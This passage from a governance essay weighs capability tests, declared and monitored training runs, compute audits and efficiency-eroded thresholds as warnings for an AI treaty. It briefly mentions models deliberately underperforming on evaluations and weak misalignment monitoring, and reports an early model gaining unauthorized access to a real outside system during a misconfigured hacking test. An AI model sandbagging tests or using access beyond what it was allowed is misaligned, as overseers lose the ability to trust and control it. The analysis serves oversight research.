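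Bova and colleagues chose these percentages for illustration, and they explain that published evaluations do not show how sensitive the tests are. They also assume that danger has one dimension, that tests never raise false alarms and that models do not underperform on purpose. The first two assumptions make testing look simpler than it is, and the third makes it look more reliable. Still, their main conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. A negative result is informative only if the tests would have caught a model above the line. METR's shortage of hard tasks for Mythos 5 suggests that real tests become scarcer as difficulty rises, much as the second example supposes.

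### Low risk, for want of ability

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a negative result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

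The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and training meant to align the models with human intentions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

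The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their reasoning partly supports waiting, since they too treat capability as what makes a model dangerous. But their reassurance depends on the models being unable to do something, which tests are poor at establishing, and that reassurance weakens with each stronger model.

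In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and its framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests and from the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. This is a sensible way to judge a model that turned out to be safe enough, but if the model had been dangerous, the same evidence would have come from the damage it did.

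### How long outsiders wait

The second claim, that the evidence comes in time, is harder to check because developers seldom announce when a training run ends. OpenAI did for GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released seven months later. The dates published in 2025 and 2026 mostly mark later stages, such as internal use, outside testing and release, so measuring from them understates the full delay.

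For example, Anthropic's report of August 14, 2026 describes the company's models as of July 15. The most capable was Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR's external review of the report's misalignment section followed on October 20, 97 days after July 15, and its review of the automated research section followed on November 5, after 113 days. By then, a newer model, Mythos 5.1, was already out, and Anthropic had published its assessment of it.

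Other assessments also came out weeks or months after what they assessed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on October 28, 2025, covered models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. METR (2026) was quicker to review Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was dated February 11, 2026, and published its review on March 12. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. The study covered the four weeks to March 16, and METR published it on May 19.

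Tests before release are faster but hurried. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It had said of Mythos 5 that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer. Internal use can begin before any of these tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding rules on internal deployment. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

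Sometimes even the developer does not know that its model has demonstrated a worrying capability. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a hacking test. The testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the setup. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases in the summer and found three others. It discovered this one only in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering more transcripts to share with METR, and described it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

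Rival governments know less than the developer at every stage. They can test a released model themselves, but for an internal one they depend on spies, leaks or whatever the company chooses to publish. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) observes that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from AI companies. The voluntary American arrangement described earlier gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before release, but gives the Chinese government no access. In the earlier made-up example, action still helped for one month after the forbidden model existed, so a report that took 30 days would use up that month.

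The delays are due more to limited access than to technology. For its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR interviewed employees and received internal data over about eleven weeks, ending in late October. It published on November 5, soon after the last data arrived. An inspector with continuous access of this kind could probably report within weeks, and could insist on hearing about internal models. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* suggests that developers disclose which internal and external teams will test a model, with what resources and for how long. Outsiders would then at least know when to expect results. Testing models during training could produce results even earlier.

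But the evidence that would convince a rival may also help it catch up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. If an American company withholds such evidence from its competitors, it would hardly send it to a Chinese inspector. This weakens the claim that demonstrations are easy to share. A government can let foreigners watch a model break into a test network, but a fuller account of what the model can do and how fast its successors are improving is a trade secret.

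### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic ran into the timing problem under its own policy, which has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that a year brings what would otherwise have taken two. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more people or buying more chips is not enough. Further acceleration must also look likely if the trend continues. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this second route applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling.

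On November 10, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In it, the company declared that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and how fast its work was advancing overall, not because of anything it had seen current models do. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the whole company.

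Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. In its first filing, on October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

Even people with access to the data had not settled the matter by observation. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward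 thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No available measurement of research progress can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule of waiting for proof would have left them arguing for months while the research went on.

Anthropic conceded part of the argument for acting early by allowing expectations to count. Its forecast is still much closer to capability than a chip order is, because it draws on the performance of real models and the pace of real research. But it lacks the advantage of a demonstration, which others can check. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of the redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

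The consequences were also mild. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for insider threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves", and doing ambitious security research. It does not call for a halt. Under a treaty with heavier consequences, governments would have a strong motive to avoid making such a forecast. A government that wanted to keep building could predict slower progress, and its rivals would have no demonstration to contradict it.

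## The case for declaring training runs and monitoring them in progress

Some researchers would base an agreement on training runs, which take place after a data center is built and before a model is finished. Developers would declare each large run before starting it, and inspectors would monitor the run until it ended. Declarations and monitoring would provide more specific evidence than chip orders because they concern a particular model, and the evidence would arrive while the developer could still stop the run.

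*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 large language model, sets out the design that later proposals build on. It compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on their configuration and how long they run. Nuclear inspectors therefore have to know what a plant does with its centrifuges. AI chips are similar because a harmless model and an illegal one may differ only in their code and data. Shavit also assumes that a state will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing inspection would expose the state, so the system mainly has to make secret cheating difficult.

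### From the declaration to the first test

A laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would first declare the size of the run, the cluster and the start date. It would also commit to its training data and settings without revealing them, by handing over a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered. If the laboratory later showed inspectors a different dataset, the hash would not match. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is a problem because much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way. Developers do far more of this training now than when Shavit pointed out the gap.

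Inspectors would then compare the declaration with a directory of who owns which chips. Shavit thought this directory was feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for tampering.

The owner should also account for how the chips were used, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. The owner has to show that too little chip time is left over for a violation. In the example, 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, and the declared run takes 2.9 million of them. If inspectors can confirm that another 5.5 million were used to answer users' questions, 0.6 million remain unexplained, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too little for a second run of 10²⁶ FLOP but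 enough for one of 10²⁵, so a lower threshold requires more exact accounting.

To learn what the chips actually did, inspectors need records. A large model occupies many chips, each holding a piece of the weights. In Shavit's design, built-in software on each chip would save a copy of its piece at random moments and log the hash. If a chip does this every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one copy in a month, which means that inspectors can rely on sampling. Suppose a secret run uses 4% of a stock of 100,000 chips for a year, enough for slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP on Shavit's assumptions. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all miss it is about

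*(1 − 0.04 × 0.95)ⁿ*

This falls to 10% when *n* is 60, or five chips a month.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. With ten million chips in use, each three times as fast as an H100, the estimate was about 232, when the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors. The number needed grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity, so it would be about 1,500 for the 200 million H100-equivalents that the *AI 2040* scenario assumes for 2029. If inspectors only had to catch runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, that would fall to about 150.

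The logged copies are useful only if inspectors can match them to a declared run. The developer therefore keeps a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and regular checkpoints (saved versions of the whole model). Inspectors choose some of the segments between neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training from the first checkpoint, and see whether the result is close to the second. Small hardware variations prevent an exact match. If 5% of the segments were false, a random check of 50 would include at least one false segment 92% of the time. Recognizing it as false is harder. Researchers have fooled early versions of this test, and Shavit left open the problem of designing one that could withstand a well-funded forger.

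Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, keep most of these checks but try not to depend on any one of them. They divide the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared data centers do any other large job? Are there undeclared data centers? A cheat will look for the question inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

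Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. The first is security features inside the chips, as in Shavit's design. The next two are devices outside the chips, namely network taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips and sensors that measure things like power use. If a cluster draws more power than its declared work needs, or the work seems oddly slow, the declaration may be incomplete. Some versions of these devices would work with chips already in use, which Shavit's built-in software might not. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

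Inspectors could also test the model before it is finished. Baker and colleagues think states could verify a rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals of training compute. The developer would load a checkpoint onto a secured cluster, and inspectors would run the agreed tests there.

### What a half-finished run reveals

Halfway through a run, inspectors could know how much compute it had used, what kinds of data had gone in, and how quickly the model was improving. Developers usually follow improvement through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) summarizes the research on scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute. A common form is

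*loss = E + a × (training compute)⁻ᵇ*

where *E* is the part that no amount of training removes, and developers find *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to smaller runs. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives a well-known example. The company fitted such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, it used the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was accurate.

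A verifier could check a declaration by comparing the loss halfway through training with the loss that the declared compute and methods would produce. If the actual loss were much lower, the developer might have found a better algorithm or left some of the training out of the declaration, and either possibility would be worth asking about.

Particular skills are harder to forecast. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, but a smooth improvement in loss can produce a sudden improvement at a task. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. With an 80% success rate on each step, it completes the task about 1% of the time. That rises to 36% with a 95% success rate per step, and to 82% with 99%. A tester who saw the 1% result might reasonably conclude that the danger was remote.

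OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But it also reported a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

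These forecasts mostly compare separate models of different sizes, and checkpoints from an unfinished run are harder to interpret. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of a run, and loss often drops noticeably at that stage, so a model stopped halfway tends to be worse than one planned to finish there. It also hasn't had its post-training, so testers would need to give it a short version before it could follow instructions reliably. If a checkpoint fails a capability test halfway through, that is therefore even less reassuring than a failure at the end of the run. A success is much more informative, because a checkpoint that can break into a test network has already demonstrated that capability to inspectors, and the developer can still stop the run.

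### Larger clusters give less warning

How long inspectors have depends on the size of the cluster:

*duration = training FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)*

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100 and 40% utilization.

| Training compute | 100,000 H100s | 1.4 million H100-equivalents |
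|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 21 days |

The larger cluster has somewhat more capacity than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. A run would take longer if the developer gave it only part of a cluster or achieved lower utilization. But the durations in the second column are already close to what the largest sites could achieve.

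If inspectors learned of a 10²⁶ FLOP run only when it started, they would have four weeks before it finished on the smaller cluster and two days on the larger. By comparison, METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, a finished model. Random records would not help much during the two-day run, because a chip that logs a copy every ten days on average has only an 18% chance of logging one in that time. Inspectors could still expect to find evidence afterward by examining a dozen of the chips involved, but the model would already have been trained.

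Notice therefore has to come before a training run starts. If an agreement required a hypothetical 60 days' notice, the lead time would be 89 days on the smaller cluster and 62 on the larger. Most of that warning would come from the notice period, which faster chips would not shorten.

Tests during the run need similar protection. An agreement could require training to pause at set amounts of compute until the test results are in. The developer could use the chips to answer users' questions in the meantime, so they would not sit idle. A developer racing competitors would still dislike the delay, since three pauses of ten business days each would stretch a two-day run to just over six weeks.

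### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Rules about individual large runs leave out much of the research that makes those runs productive. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only the runs would create a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods and capabilities could jump once a run is approved. Rivals might also steal the unused methods. Davidson has a similar worry about unused chips. Lifland also argues that a rule requiring approval before each run needs audited accounts of compute, since a company could otherwise train on chips nobody was checking.

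*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on November 17, proposes a way for companies to report how they use compute. A company would log every job, including the type of chip, the hours used, who started the job and what data went into it. It would then convert the hours to a common unit and use both AI and people to sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The report would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of projects the company had classified as harmless.

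In an example invented by Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under their plan, companies would shift compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They say they published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

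Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They argue that with further auditing measures, the error could be about 6% even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer with 1.4 million H100-equivalents could misreport 84,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Likewise, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research might be using 21%. Accounts with that much error could show that a company had cut back sharply, but they could not rule out a large secret run.

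The sorting may cause more trouble than the counting. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define, and they worry that companies might stretch the categories without anyone explicitly deciding to deceive. Their auditors would also need unusual access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. The highest would use surprise inspections and continuous monitoring to catch active deception, but they don't think it is feasible yet. Reports every two weeks also could not replace advance notice, because a two-day run could begin and end between them.

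### Runs that nobody declares

A state that intends to cheat will not declare the training run, but that omission would itself be a violation. Compute accounting also makes it harder to hide the run in a declared data center, because the state would have to explain the missing chip-hours.

This doesn't help with chips that inspectors have never found. Shavit acknowledges that many older chips lack the necessary security features and that governments may be unable to locate them, which limits how small a run his system could reliably detect. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that China could hide 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Together, those chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, and the monitoring system would show nothing unusual.

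A secret run might also use many small sites, so Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. They would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for hidden buildings. Declarations would help that search a little by letting intelligence agencies concentrate on the chips and sites that inspectors had not covered. But a system built around declared runs is unlikely to give much warning of a large hidden cluster.

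### What inspectors might learn besides

Monitoring can also reveal too much. Daley discusses an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access needed to check an arms agreement may expose weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. He thinks the problem is self-reinforcing in AI. Restricting what inspectors see leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same records.

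The secrets are valuable because a rival that obtained the weights would have the model itself, and one that learned the training methods could improve its own model.

Shavit proposes keeping the secrets on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors would receive hashes during the run. Later, the developer would load the real data and checkpoints onto the cluster, the inspectors' tests would run there, and only the agreed result would leave it. Both sides would have to believe that the cluster did nothing else, which is hard to prove when a rival helped build it.

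MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an AI auditing institute, in August 2026. AVERI tested the model without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and gave Google a confidential report. This shows that a developer can submit a major model to a test without either side handing over its secrets. But parts of the arrangement still depended on trusting Google, and the pilot could not verify some things. Google also took part willingly, and a suspicious rival state would be harder to work with.

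Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove much of the need for trust. They let someone prove a statement, such as that a run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else. Shavit thought in 2023 that they were too inefficient for the largest runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats these proofs as a second option until they mature.

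How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule. The total compute of a run reveals fairly little, but Cankaya doubts that totals are enough to catch secret development or use. He wants records detailed enough to identify every computation, and would keep them inside the monitored facility. If he is right, an agreement that requires only totals would be easier to sign but also easier to evade.

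### Equipment that nobody has finished

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or enforce rules on AI. Those a treaty would need most, including meters on chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, were among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Existing rules, such as the European Union's extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, still depend on figures that developers supply themselves.

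Security is another difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protections chip makers build into their products. If the protections in existing AI chips proved inadequate, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, would avoid this by attaching network taps to existing machines. He requires that the system use available components, take weeks or months to install and cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. He published the design as a draft in June 2026 to invite criticism, and engineers would still have to show that they can meet these requirements.

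Any such system would also produce false alarms. A hash may fail to match because someone cheated, but also because of a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, and that cheats would take advantage if governments routinely excused faults. He therefore wants long testing beforehand and a fixed procedure for investigating mismatches. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, which would mean about 50 wrong labels per thousand jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are trying to defeat it.

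Some monitoring could begin with existing technology. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, if states let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programs are also ready to use, though Baker and colleagues point out that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on access would make an early agreement technically easier but politically harder, because it might require inspectors in the largest data centers all the time, whereas the dispute in 1963 was over a few inspections a year.

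## Whether training compute still predicts capability as algorithms improve

A government can use chip orders, building sites and declared training runs to work out how much computation a rival can do. These signs warn of a dangerous capability only as far as compute predicts capability, and that link weakens as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Developers can build better models every year without exceeding a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers agree that the compute needed for a given performance is falling, but their central estimates of how fast differ more than tenfold.

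### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. To measure its growth, researchers fix a level of performance and compare the compute needed to reach it in different years. If a test score that took 9 × 10²³ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²³ this year, efficiency has tripled. The saving can come from a better model design, a better training procedure or better data.

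For some time, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3x a year. It comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They studied pretraining, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

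Ho later explained in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that his model had wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

### Why newer estimates reach 60x

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year. The lower figure is the 2024 estimate. The higher comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effects of post-training.

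Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, he drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The slope of the line gives the factor by which the required compute fell each year. The median across scores was 16x and the weighted average was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Estimates for individual scores ranged from about 2x to about 30,000x, and some lines were based on only two or three models. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

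These figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a capability level falls after one developer has reached it. Unlike the leader, followers know the level is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

One reader objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions, but still thought 3x was too low for catch-up. The two disagreed about the method but made similar forecasts, that the compute needed for a high score on the index would fall by about 13x over the year to September 2026.

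Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid relying on any one test. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, and related a model's position on it to its training compute:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as methods improve. They estimated *k* from families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for *k*, imply that it falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

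Because *k* is in the exponent, a modest change in it changes the answer a lot. Three generations of Meta's Llama models implied gains of 5x, 4x and 20x a year, and the full range was 1x to 50x. Ho's best guess in 2026, including post-training, was 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including data that other models produce. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities using 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so distillation helps a follower far more than it helps whoever trains the first model at a new level.

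Other measurements are lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of about 1.6x a year with the data and model size held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7.5 months. These are only weak confirmation of one another, because one is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another comes from the prices of running open models. Much of the spread in published numbers probably reflects such differences in what people measured. The rest comes from small samples, since developers seldom disclose training compute.

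### When a capability falls below the line

Given a yearly gain *g* and a capability that needs *C* FLOP today, the erosion of a threshold is easy to calculate:

*compute needed after t years = C / gᵗ*

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and an agreement monitors runs above 10²⁴, the upper limit in the 2025 draft treaty. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold to reach that threshold, which takes ln(100)/ln(*g*) years if it falls by a factor of *g* each year. The table also shows the results if the starting figure is ten times too high or too low.

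| Yearly gain | Years to reach 10²⁴ from 10²⁵ | From 10²⁶ | From 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 100,000 H100s, and satellite analysts have a good chance of noticing a site that size. A month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a thousand, which are easy to miss. So the early indicators weaken along with the threshold.

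The formula assumes that *g* stays constant and is the same for every capability. Scher's results for different scores suggest that neither assumption is safe. And nobody knows *C* for most of the capabilities governments fear.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the modern parts of a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with older equivalents one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most parts made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while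 multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching to Transformers saved 352x. A better balance between model size and training data added 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x.

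The product is about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year, compared with 22,000x in the 2024 study. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total came from the two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of training compute. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been just 20x. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones.

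Part of the apparent yearly progress in efficiency came from training ever larger models with a design that dates from 2017. In one of the paper's scenarios, developers keep enlarging Transformers that have a single recent refinement. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as plain Transformers, so against that baseline there is no yearly progress. If a treaty stopped training runs from growing, much of the measured progress might stop too. Even if efficiency kept improving 2.1x a year, the compute needed for the capability in the example would take 6.2 years to fall below the line.

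That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a discovery of this kind saves the most compute on the capabilities that currently need the most. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new design cuts the compute needed for a small model by 10x, from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability by 100x, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, all at once. An agreement might then work for several years and fail suddenly, without any trend that would let people see the failure coming.

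The experiments are also small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left out post-training and anything developed after 2023. The study is good evidence that a single yearly figure can mislead, but weaker evidence that erosion will be slow.

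### How much compute a discovery takes

A limit on compute might also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

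The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing them, however, could require many chips for a short time. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap at the compute used for GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s per developer. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

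The Transformer's inventors could find it with very little compute, even though its biggest efficiency gains came at large scale. This weakens the hope that scale-dependence will protect a compute threshold. Other ideas may be harder to find with so little compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may look mediocre, or even harmful, in small experiments, and researchers held below a compute cap might discard them.

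Barnett's data can't show how common this is, because he counted only published successes. His totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed a method at scale. But researchers short of chips would probably waste less compute.

Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used per innovation grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median total in 2028 would be 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But a treaty that limited individual runs to 10²⁴ FLOP would have less effect than his figure suggests, because he added together all the experiments in a paper.

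### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to be a good guide. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. A model's size doesn't determine its training compute, since a developer can train a small model on more text, but the example shows how quickly a large model can lose its lead.

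Hooker also pointed out that better data, post-training and computation at the time of use can all raise capability without a larger training run. She doubted that anyone could choose the right compute threshold in advance, because researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at a given scale. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

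Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that governments must lower the compute threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. Keeping up with algorithmic progress quickly becomes demanding. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to keep the same margin, and about 36 H100s can perform that much computation in a month. At 10x a year, one H100 could reach the new threshold in a month, and at 60x, in about three hours.

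Barnett adds that if algorithms keep improving unchecked, compute limits will probably stop working at some point, for example if a single consumer chip becomes enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. A falling threshold therefore works only for a limited time, and how long depends on whether anyone can slow the research.

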